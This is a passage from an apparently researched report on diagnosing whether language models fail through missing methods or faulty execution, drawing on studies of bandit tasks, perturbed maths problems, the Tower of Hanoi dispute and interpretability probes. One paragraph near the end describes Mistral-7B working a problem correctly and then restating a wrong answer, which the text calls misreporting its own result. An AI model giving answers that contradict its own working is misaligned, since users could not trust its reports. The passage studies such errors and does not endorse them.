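Another of their tests, more useful for diagnosis, asks a model to write an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge whether the text is an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini 0.03. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that some models have conflicting notions of the same concept. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that broke it, and then recognised that the line didn't rhyme. GPT-4o could evidently apply the rule when judging but failed to write a line that followed it, which is closer to a slip in execution than to having only memorised a description of the rule.

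Disagreement alone doesn't show which answer was wrong. In a similar test, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that the two were third cousins. When asked to grade that answer, it did not accept it.

### Are stating and using separate skills?

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that language models learn to explain procedures and to carry them out as two separate abilities. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger. When asked how to compare decimals, it described the procedure correctly, used the same two numbers as its example, and concluded that 9.90 > 9.11. Zhang explains that a model trained to predict the next token learns descriptions of procedures and the results of carrying them out as different kinds of text, and nothing in the training makes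 one guide the other. Zhang adds that the feed-forward layers, which have to produce the result of a product such as 43 × 78, can't multiply exactly and store patterns instead.

The decimal example supports only part of this. Claude compared the numbers correctly when the comparison came up inside an explanation, so it had a working procedure that the question alone didn't trigger. The point about multiplication applies to a model that has to produce the answer in a single step. Long multiplication needs only single-digit products and additions, so a model that writes these out never has to multiply two large numbers directly. Zhang deliberately excluded tools and written scaffolds. Zhang also expects reasoning models to have similar limits, but did not test them.

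It is easier to defend the weaker claim that models are more prone than people to state a method correctly but misapply it, or to misstate it but apply it correctly. A model's correct statement is then weaker evidence that it can use the method than a person's would be, and its wrong statement is weaker evidence that it can't. GPT-4o's results with tools suggest the second point.

### Computing the right action and taking another

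The gap is easiest to see when the method dictates a single action. In a bandit problem, a player has several buttons that pay random rewards, each with its own average, and wants the largest total from a fixed number of presses. Pressing the best button so far pays well now, but a button the player has hardly tried may turn out to be better. The upper-confidence-bound rule gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest. In its standard form,

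score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number for that button. Suppose that red has averaged 0.6 over 20 presses and blue 0.4 over 2. The bonuses are 0.56 and 1.76, so the scores are 1.16 and 2.16, and the rule picks blue. A button with no presses has an unlimited bonus and always comes first.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this rule, compute the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses. They counted its working as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, which it did 87 percent of the time. When the working was correct, it took the optimal action in only 21 percent of cases and a "greedy" one, pressing the best-scoring button among those it had already tried, in 58 percent. The paper's introduction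 puts the greedy share at 64 percent, and it is not entirely clear whether the 21 and 58 percent figures are shares of the correct calculations or of all decisions. On either reading, the model followed its own correct working no more than about a quarter of the time.

These are reporting errors, like those of Claude Sonnet 4 on the logic problems, but here they are usual rather than rare. Gemma's typical error was to avoid buttons it had not pressed, since the greedy button and the optimal one can differ only when an untried button has the highest score. When Schmied and colleagues made it try every button at the start of the game, its results came close to those of the rule. That fits the same explanation, but it doesn't show that Gemma then followed the rule, because pressing the best button so far may do almost as well once a player has tried them all.

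The 87 percent may also overstate the model's knowledge. In ordinary games with ten buttons, it left about a third of them untried. If it did the same here, it could often have identified the highest score just by finding a button with no presses.

### When harder cases look like a failure to act

Outside such games, a model can diagnose a problem correctly, act on the diagnosis and still get a bad result. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), a model manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden factors, such as congestion at the port or a surge in demand, drive the importer's costs. Each week the model sees noisy symptoms, places an order and writes down its reasons, and another language model records which problems it named.

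A skill score compares the model's total cost with two others:

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) ÷ (cost of simple rule − cost of reference)

The simple rule tops up the stock to a fixed level without using the symptoms. The reference program gets the same symptoms as the model and updates its estimate of each hidden factor by Bayes's rule. Its one advantage is that it has the simulation's true probabilities. In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Claude Sonnet 5 saved $562 and the reference saved $2,169, which gives a skill of 562 ÷ 2,169, or 0.26.

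| Model | Problems named | Skill | Ran out of stock in weeks when it named the problem | Ran out in weeks when it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |

Every model ran out of stock more often in the weeks when it named the problem than in the weeks when it missed it. Deb and Krishnan explain that weeks bad enough to notice are also bad enough to empty the shelves. Someone who saw only the fourth column would miss this and might conclude that the models recognise a problem and then fail to deal with it a quarter to a third of the time.

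An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are 100 mild weeks and 100 severe ones, and the importer runs out of stock in 10 percent of the mild weeks and 40 percent of the severe ones, whether or not the model names the problem. The model names the problem in 50 mild weeks and 90 severe ones. Stock then runs out in 5 + 36 = 41 of those 140 weeks, or 29 percent. In the other 60 weeks, it runs out 5 + 4 = 9 times, or 15 percent. These rates are similar to the real ones, even though naming the problem has no effect in the example. To measure a failure to act, a tester has to compare cases of equal difficulty. The same caution applies to definitions, because writing one is usually easier than using the concept.

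The skill scores avoid this flaw because every model faced the same shocks. By these scores, all four models named problems about equally well, but two did worse overall than a rule that ignores the symptoms. The errors differed between models. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported a blocked port but counted the 104 units stuck in transit as usable stock, and stopped ordering by sea while its shelves were empty. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised a two-week canal closure, then fixed its freight rates for four weeks and ordered 80 units on top of the 117 already in transit, when it was selling about 20 a week.

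According to Deb and Krishnan, the models' main difficulty is turning a correct belief into the action it calls for. That doesn't tell us whether the models had a sound method for choosing the action. A model can identify a blocked port without knowing how much to order while it is blocked, and the prompt gave no advice on strategy. When congestion lasts for weeks, stopping orders until it clears is intuitive but costly, and a model that does this may simply lack a valid method. To find out, a tester would have to ask the model for its ordering rule as well as its diagnosis.

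### Carrying a familiar method to a changed problem

Detecting selection errors requires a different kind of pair, in which the two problems look alike but need different methods. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students rewrote 279 of the hardest problems from the MATH set in two ways. One small change left the original method valid, and another made it fail.

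| Model | Original problem | Changed, same method works | Changed, same method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |

The drop in the last column doesn't by itself show that models carried over the old method. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that the problems in that column are also harder, so the drop could come from the difficulty, the type of change, or both. Telling which requires examining the models' solutions.

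In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten and 10 consecutive groups, so the answer is 10 ÷ 120 = 1/12. In the changed problem, the three present in a set order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter sat next to the second and the second next to the third. Order now matters, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possibilities. The second presenter can have any of the 10 seats, and the two neighbours can present first and third in 2 ways, so 20 possibilities qualify and the answer is 20 ÷ 720 = 1/36.

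Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that all three people must have been sitting consecutively and answered 1/12. They must have been, but the second presenter must also be the one in the middle, which happens in a third of those cases. Counting unordered groups is valid when order doesn't matter, so this is a selection error. Claude answered correctly in 10 of Huang and colleagues' 20 runs, and about 3 of the 10 failures came from this mistake. The successes suggest that Claude had a suitable method but didn't always choose it.

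In another of their examples, the original problem asked for all the whole numbers that satisfy an equation, and the changed problem asked for only the smallest. O1-mini failed in five of 20 runs, each time by correctly finding 10 and 13 but giving both instead of only 10. Huang and colleagues count this as memorising what the original question wanted, but the method was sound and only the final answer was wrong.

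They read 20 error cases and estimate that carried-over methods and assumptions caused 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If they read 20 for each model, these figures represent 8 and 5 cases, and the true rates could be from about 19 to 64 percent for o1-mini and 9 to 49 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The sample came only from problems where the model had solved the original or the easier variant, so the estimates don't cover the model's other failures.

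Giving models the original problem with its solution helped them solve some of the changed problems, but misled them on others that they had solved without it. Most models improved by less than five points overall.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports how newer models performed on competition problems after 13 kinds of change to the text. Accuracy fell on average by 3 percent for GPT-5.4, 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 52 percent for Claude 4.6 Opus. The changes affect how a problem looks but not the method it requires. A model can handle scrambled text well and still miss a small change that rules out the usual method, so the results don't measure how common that selection error is today.

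### Spotting a defect only when asked

Sometimes no method fits because the question itself is defective. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) collects such questions in a set called FaultyScience. One gives a classifier's accuracy as 95 percent, its precision as 90 percent and its recall as 85 percent on balanced data, and asks for the F1 score. GPT-4 put precision and recall into the formula and got 0.874. But the three figures can't all be true. Among 1,000 cases, half of them positive, 85 percent recall means 425 positives found and 75 missed, and 90 percent precision then means about 47 false alarms. That makes about 122 errors and an accuracy of about 88 percent. When asked whether the question had a problem, GPT-4 identified the inconsistency.

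The table gives the share of 1,000 defective questions in which each model pointed out a defect.

| Model | Asked to answer | Also told to mention anything that prevents an answer | Asked whether the question has an issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

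Ahn and colleagues conclude that the models have knowledge of the defects but don't use it when answering. The scores in the last column aren't enough to support this conclusion, because every question in the test was defective. A model that objected to every question would score 100 percent, and Ahn and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this prompt on sound questions. The models' explanations are better evidence than the scores. GPT-4 identified the real contradiction in the F1 question, which a model that objects to everything would be unlikely to do.

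They compared 646 pairs of responses in which GPT-4 identified the defect when judging but not when answering. In about 35 percent, it did the arithmetic without checking the premise. For instance, one question involves a player holding 561 club cards from a deck of 543, and GPT-4 added and subtracted to get 93. In about another 25 percent, it answered the part of the question that made sense, which isn't always a mistake. One question wrongly equates two ways of treating metal and then asks how enthalpy matters in metallurgy. A helpful expert might well answer the second part, though preferably after correcting the first.

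Even people found it hard to agree on what counts as defective. The two annotators disagreed about 13,198 of 17,991 candidate questions. The test used only questions that both had marked as defective.

A training experiment gives some support to the claim that the knowledge was already there. Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own judgements and answers for other questions in the set, with no judgements from a stronger model. After training, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 67.8 percent on prompts that simply asked for an answer, while its score on a set of hard science questions barely changed (from 34.2 to 33.9 percent). But the training also taught the model that questions like these often deserve an objection, so some of the gain may come from a greater willingness to object.

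### Telling a misused method from a memorised description

A reminder can help separate a sound method from its faulty application. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested whether models can use what they recognise about another person's beliefs. For example, a story might describe a shopper who picks up a sealed box of mouldy biscuits. One question asks whether the shopper knows about the mould, and another asks what the shopper will do next. Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions about beliefs correctly 99.4 percent of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9 percent of the time.

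Each question had two options, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. Llama's score of 28.9 percent means it regularly chose the wrong option, perhaps because it predicted what someone who knew the facts would do. Reminding it of the person's mental state raised the score to 63.2 percent. The reminder gave no rule for predicting behaviour, so Llama must have been able to make some use of the belief once the prompt pointed it out. This is evidence that it had a method it wasn't applying, although 63 percent is not far above chance.

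Saxena and colleagues note that such a recovery shows the ordinary test understated what the model could do, but not that the model already had all the knowledge it needed. Help can also cause new errors. When the researchers gave Llama an answered question from a related story, it predicted behaviour correctly 66 percent of the time, but its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2 to 14.0 percent.

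The evidence that a model has a sound method but applies it badly is strongest when the model states the method correctly, uses it correctly on some new problems, and can identify what went wrong when it failed. Claude Sonnet 4's two answers about decimals come close to this, as does GPT-4o's verdict on its own rhyme. Gemma's calculations in the bandit game are good evidence that it could carry out the rule up to the last step. If a model states a method correctly but regularly does worse than chance, it is probably following some other rule, and the tester should look for that rule before concluding that the model lacks the stated method.

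A model that had only memorised a description of the method would define it in familiar words but do no better than chance on simple new cases, even with reminders. For the car problem, it would recite "total distance divided by total time", average the speeds in every version, and approve the result when asked to check it against the formula. The potemkin results don't fit this pattern overall, since the models classified about 72 percent of examples correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But an average over 32 concepts could still include some that a model can only define, so the tester has to check the particular method.

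## Supplying the method to isolate its execution

A tester can also investigate why a model fails by ruling out one possible cause. The tester puts the method and every fact it needs in the prompt, then varies only the length of the task or how much the model has to keep track of. For the car problem, the prompt would list each leg's distance and speed, and say to divide each distance by its speed, add up the times, and divide the total distance by the total time. The tester would then try journeys of 2, 20 and 200 legs.

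If a model is given the rule and gets a 2-leg journey right but a 200-leg journey wrong, lack of access to the rule can't be the reason. More likely it made a slip, lost track of the running total or stopped early. But it might also have misread a part of the rule that short journeys never test, or dropped the rule and tried a shortcut on the long journey, so the tester still has to read some of the failed traces.

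### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The most disputed test of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles of increasing size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. The models had to list every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

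Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right with 5 disks. The reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, and with a few more they never succeeded. They also wrote shorter traces on the largest puzzles, although they had room for longer ones.

Shojaee and colleagues then gave the models the standard solution as pseudocode in the prompt: move the smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and move the smaller ones back on top of it. Accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks as before. This surprised them, since following an algorithm should take far less work than finding one. They concluded that the models were poor at carrying out logical steps as well as devising a solution.

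Some readers went much further. One announced, in a social media post with 12 million views, that Apple had proved these models don't reason at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the post in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* and objected to treating a failure to write out every step as an inability to reason.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argues that the experiments' design caused the failures. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Some models also wrote that the pattern continued and that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well before the limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short unnecessarily.

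Another objection concerned the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original study counted those cases as failures.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen ran too few trials for precise figures. This is good evidence that the models could state the method, but little evidence about whether they could carry it out. The program is also a textbook exercise that the models had probably seen many times.

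In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible River Crossing cases and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also reported that the first bad move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with 10 disks. Lawsen's explanation doesn't account for bad moves that early, because a list that stopped early would still be correct up to that point. Shortcuts might explain them. The blogger Goedecke argues that past eight or nine disks, the model searches for a shortcut because there are too many steps, so the puzzle no longer tests whether it can work through the sequence.

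Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output limit directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still ran into trouble at around 8 disks, and the length of the answer could no longer be the reason.

On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. The 100-pair puzzle is long but simple, because with a boat for four, one pair can ferry each of the others across in turn, repeating the same pattern for 197 crossings. The model struggled most with 4 or 5 pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences work. But it easily solved the puzzles with a boat for two, including the 11-move puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed.

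The supplied-algorithm result is weaker than it looks for one of the two puzzles, Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. The pseudocode describes a search that tries each possible move and backs up from dead ends, so a model following it would still have to find the solution. The Hanoi pseudocode does determine every move, but it calls itself on ever smaller stacks, and the model has to keep track of those nested calls.

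Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, used a simpler rule. They numbered the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and told the model how to use the binary form of each move's number to find which disk to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. Its rightmost 1 is the third digit from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell as they asked for more moves.

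So the main Hanoi finding still holds. Reasoning models of 2025 made mistakes long before they reached their output limit, even with a correct rule in the prompt. This doesn't show that they can't reason, because the mistakes could have come from poor execution of a method they had. Results also depend heavily on how the tester divides the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that gave each Hanoi move to a separate model call and settled disagreements by voting. It completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves.

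### Looking up numbers and adding them

Even a simple puzzle requires both planning and execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one or more words and has to add their numbers to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. If the next two are "doubt" at −64 and "cable" at −32, the total becomes −39.

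In the first experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models received one word per turn and could not write out their working. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. Keeping a running total was harder, and combining it with the lookups was harder still.

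Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. One possible reason is that models do worse with longer texts. Another is that a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely, since its training rewards continuing a text in the way it has been going. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history with a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

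Both effects appeared. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect with a correct history, but their accuracy dropped as the share of errors in the history rose. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning traces didn't refer back to those answers.

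A run of mistakes late in a task may therefore have begun with a single slip. To check, the tester can correct the earlier answers and ask for the next step again. If accuracy recovers, the later mistakes are poor evidence that the model lacks the method. Deleting the old turns also helped in this task, but only because the latest total contains everything the model needs.

The researchers also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80 percent of the time.

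| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering without written working | 6 or fewer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 120 |
| Grok 4, with reasoning | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 432 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 2,176 |

DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. Every prompt included the method, so a tester who saw only DeepSeek-V3's direct answers could easily mistake a lack of room to work through the problem for a lack of understanding. These models are from 2025, and current ones would probably get further.

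### From step accuracy to task length

A simple formula shows how small differences in reliability turn into large differences in the length of task a model can finish. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps is p multiplied by itself H times. To find the length at which it succeeds with probability s, set

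pᴴ = s

and take logarithms of both sides:

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

horizon = H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

For an even chance of success, s is 0.5 and ln(s) is −0.693. With a step accuracy of 0.99, ln(p) is −0.01005, so the horizon is about 69 steps. With 0.999, ln(p) is −0.0010005 and the horizon is about 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 cuts the horizon to about a third.

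Solving the formula for step accuracy suggests that Claude Sonnet 4's 432 steps correspond to 99.95 percent accuracy per step and GPT-5's 2,176 steps to 99.99 percent. That difference would be hard to notice on a short test.

The formula also bears on the Hanoi dispute, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 0.99 per move | Success at 0.999 per move |
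|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% | 36% |

In the third column, a model that has the method exactly right but slips on one move in a hundred goes from usually succeeding to almost always failing once three more disks are added. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, and often saw accuracy drop by more than 50 percent past a certain size. They argue that a model with a real algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. They overlook that a constant slip rate would also produce a sudden collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, so the shape of the curve can't be used to tell the two explanations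 apart.

### Where the formula's assumptions fail

Sinha and colleagues call the formula illustrative, and their experiments contradict its assumption that step accuracy is constant and independent of earlier mistakes. Raju and Netrapalli also found that a constant, independent error rate fitted their results poorly. They propose that small errors in attention, the mechanism a model uses to pick out relevant earlier text, add up over a long task until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token.

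Their replacement formula has two adjustable numbers, roughly a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It fitted nearly all of their results on eight tasks. But the fit was about as good when they assumed that errors accumulate differently, so the results are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism than for the formula.

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition completely failed to match the curve. Its accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers, but followed the curve once the prompt gave a digit-by-digit procedure and avoided the word "addition". Raju and Netrapalli suspect the model had been using different procedures for different lengths. If so, supplying the method exposed a fault in how the model chose a procedure, which an average score for addition would have hidden.

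Steps also differ in difficulty. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models a full strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move per call, showing only the current position. Most moves caused almost no errors, but on a few, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time with 12 or more checkers on each side, and GPT-5.2 had the same trouble at 15. Both were allowed little reasoning. Voting didn't help on those moves because the model kept making the same mistake.

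These are stable errors in a task where the prompt supplied the method. Different models mostly failed on different moves, so the positions were probably not the cause. When Pushkin and Abbé had o4-mini plan eight moves ahead from nearby positions and combined the results, its success rate with 13 checkers a side rose from 0 to 76 percent. The model could evidently find the difficult moves when they were part of a longer sequence. A tester who asked only for the isolated move would have seen the same wrong answer every time and might have concluded that the model didn't understand the strategy.

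Shojaee and colleagues argue that random sampling can't explain the Hanoi collapse, because DeepSeek-R1 still failed at 8 disks when they removed the randomness. That rules out unlucky token choices as the main cause, but not slips in which the wrong token was the most probable one.

### Wrong calculations, missing answers and unfinished procedures

A model's answer can be marked wrong because the model calculated badly, stopped partway or never gave a readable answer. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) separated these outcomes by testing 15 open models on 55,000 arithmetic problems. Each problem starts with two numbers and lists 5 to 95 steps, such as "S5 = S4 − S2", where S4 and S2 are earlier results. The steps use only the four basic operations. Average accuracy fell from 63 percent on 5-step problems to 20 percent on 95-step ones.

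Among incorrect results, 28.8 percent of those on 5-step problems and 43.1 percent of those on 95-step problems had no readable answer. If these shares hold for all 15 models, the results divide roughly as follows:

| Result | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 63% | 20% |
| Wrong answer | 26% | 46% |
| No readable answer | 11% | 34% |

Arithmetic errors are therefore not needed to explain more than a third of the failures on the longest problems. A short output limit is unlikely to be the cause, because when a model reached the limit without answering, Panda and colleagues reran the problem with the longest limit the model supported. Models also left more procedures unfinished as the problems grew. The team measured this by counting the labelled steps in the output, which is only a rough guide because some models copied out the instructions without computing anything. Only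 37 percent of the outputs with the right number of labelled steps had every step correct.

For the ten models that usually showed their work, the researchers checked each step against the model's own earlier values, so that one mistake didn't make every later step count as wrong. The share of steps completed correctly before the first error fell from 89 percent on the shortest problems to 28 percent on the longest. Wrong calculations were the most common first error. Tracking errors, such as using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step, rose from 22.5 to 36.3 percent of first errors.

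Large numbers explain only part of the decline. Some problems produced values with more than a hundred digits, and the models did much worse on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction. But accuracy also fell, from about 60 to 34 percent, on problems where every value stayed below 100. Some recorded errors came from loose rounding. When the team accepted values within 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the share of steps that one model, Magistral, completed before its first error rose from 52 to 85 percent.

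The study also includes a clear case of a model misreporting its own result. On a five-step problem with the answer 8, Mistral-7B gave 12, then worked through every step correctly to 8, and then gave 12 again. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it included instructions both to show all the intermediate steps and to output only the answer. Scoring used the first answer a model gave, even if it came before the working. The study did not test any commercial frontier models, so its rates are weak evidence about the best current systems.

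Anyone who repeats the test can use Panda and colleagues' categories to choose a repair. If the answer is missing, the tester can specify a clearer format or ask again. If the procedure is unfinished, the tester can ask the model to continue from its last correct line. If the model miscalculated or copied a value wrongly, a calculator or program can handle that step. None of these repairs would help a model that had misunderstood the procedure, so a repair that works is further evidence that the fault was in execution.

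### Does help reveal a method or teach it?

A model that solves the car problem after reading the rule may have already known the rule or may have learned it only then. The same doubt applies to the worked examples that helped models read nested sentences, and to brief training.

Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this for reasoning in general in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained further to reason at length. They left its weights unchanged and adjusted its internal activations at selected moments to prompt steps such as checking a result. On two sets of mathematics problems, this closed up to 91 percent of the gap between base models and trained reasoning models, with adjustments at only 12 percent of the tokens. They conclude that the base models already had the reasoning skills and that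 training mostly teaches a model when to use them.

The small size of the intervention supports this, since a few nudges are unlikely to teach a model a new skill. But the researchers used a trained reasoning model to decide when to nudge and in which direction, and knowing what kind of step to take next can be a large part of solving a problem. The 91 percent is also their best result, not a typical one. The study provides good evidence that base models can carry out many of the individual steps, but weaker evidence that they have the complete method.

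Wen and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. When they counted only attempts with acceptable reasoning, a trained model stayed ahead even after 1,024 attempts. If a skill never appears in a thousand unaided attempts, the model doesn't have it for most practical purposes.

Irrelevant help is a useful control. Any addition to a prompt may improve the answer simply by making the model write more or take more care. For the car problem, a tester could compare these additions, each on fresh versions of the question:

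| Added to the prompt | What better results would suggest |
|---|---|
| An equally long passage on compound interest | Longer prompts help, whatever they contain |
| "Check that your method suits this journey" | The model had a suitable method and wasn't choosing it |
| The full rule | The model can follow the rule, and may have just learned it |
| A worked example with different numbers | The same, or the model may be copying the layout |
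| A false rule, such as averaging the speeds | Nothing good; if the model obeys it as readily as the true rule, success with the true rule shows only obedience |

The less a successful hint reveals about the solution, the stronger the evidence that the model already had the method. The comparison with irrelevant help matters even for short hints, because "check your method" may work only by making the model try again.

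The test should include problem types that the worked example doesn't cover. If the example is a journey with two equal legs, the test should include journeys with three legs or unequal distances, and perhaps a question about average fuel consumption, which also requires dividing one total by another. A model that improves only on journeys with two equal legs has probably learned a template, as Llama 3.1 8B did when Nezhurina and colleagues trained it on the Alice problem. Improvement on all the types shows that the model now has a general ability, though it could have learned this from the example.

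Attempts the model made before receiving help can help show whether it already had the method. If 5 of 100 divide total distance by total time, with sound steps throughout, the model already had the method and the help made it more likely to use it. If none do, and only the full rule produces correct answers, the tester should assume that the prompt supplied the method. That is a problem for anyone who plans to use the model without supplying the equations, but not for an engineer who will supply them for every calculation.

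## Looking for the method inside the model

A tester who has a model's weights can look for a method directly instead of inferring it from answers. If a model gets the car problem wrong, its internal state just before the answer might contain the right total time, or even the right speed. That would suggest a fault in application. Testers who can only send questions to a commercial model can't run most of these tests, so the evidence comes mainly from small open models and from laboratories that examine their own models.

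### Probes, patching and attribution graphs

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each token. The model's activations are the values of all these parts for a given input.

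A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a piece of information from a model's activations. For the car problem, a researcher could run the model on thousands of journeys, record the activations just before each answer, and train a probe to predict the total time. If the probe gives the right total on new journeys, the activations contain enough information to recover it.

Activation patching, which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used to change a name inside the network, takes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on one prompt and saves the activations from one part of the network, then runs it on a similar prompt that has a different answer. Finally, the researcher repeats the second run with the saved activations swapped in. If the answer moves towards the first run's answer, that part influences the output. In the car problem, the researcher could save activations from a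 240 km trip that takes 8 hours and insert them into the run where the trip takes 5 hours. An answer of 30 km/h would suggest that those activations carry the total time and that the model divides by it.

An attribution graph maps how a model got from one prompt to one output. Researchers train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the model's neuron blocks using features that are easier to interpret, such as one that responds to Texas. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones and keep the strongest links. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a graph that Anthropic made of Claude 3.5 Haiku naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One route runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and another runs directly from Dallas to Austin. Such graphs are approximate, so researchers check them by changing a feature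 and observing the effect on the output.

A probe can show that the total time is in the model's activations, and patching can show that the answer depends on it. Neither shows that the model has a general procedure for average speed, because a shortcut that works only for two-leg trips might also use the total time. To show that it does, researchers have to work out the procedure's steps, find the model using the same steps on new problems, and correctly predict what happens when they alter one.

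### Adding correctly but missing a wrong sum

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) used probes and patching to explain why four small models had great difficulty spotting an error in a sum they could complete correctly. They gave the models solutions containing lines such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" and asked whether the solutions were valid. All four could correctly complete 5 + 8, but Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly judged both the flawed solution and its sound counterpart in only 12 percent of pairs. That rose to about 60 percent when the wrong number appeared only once, so that the equation and the conclusion gave different totals.

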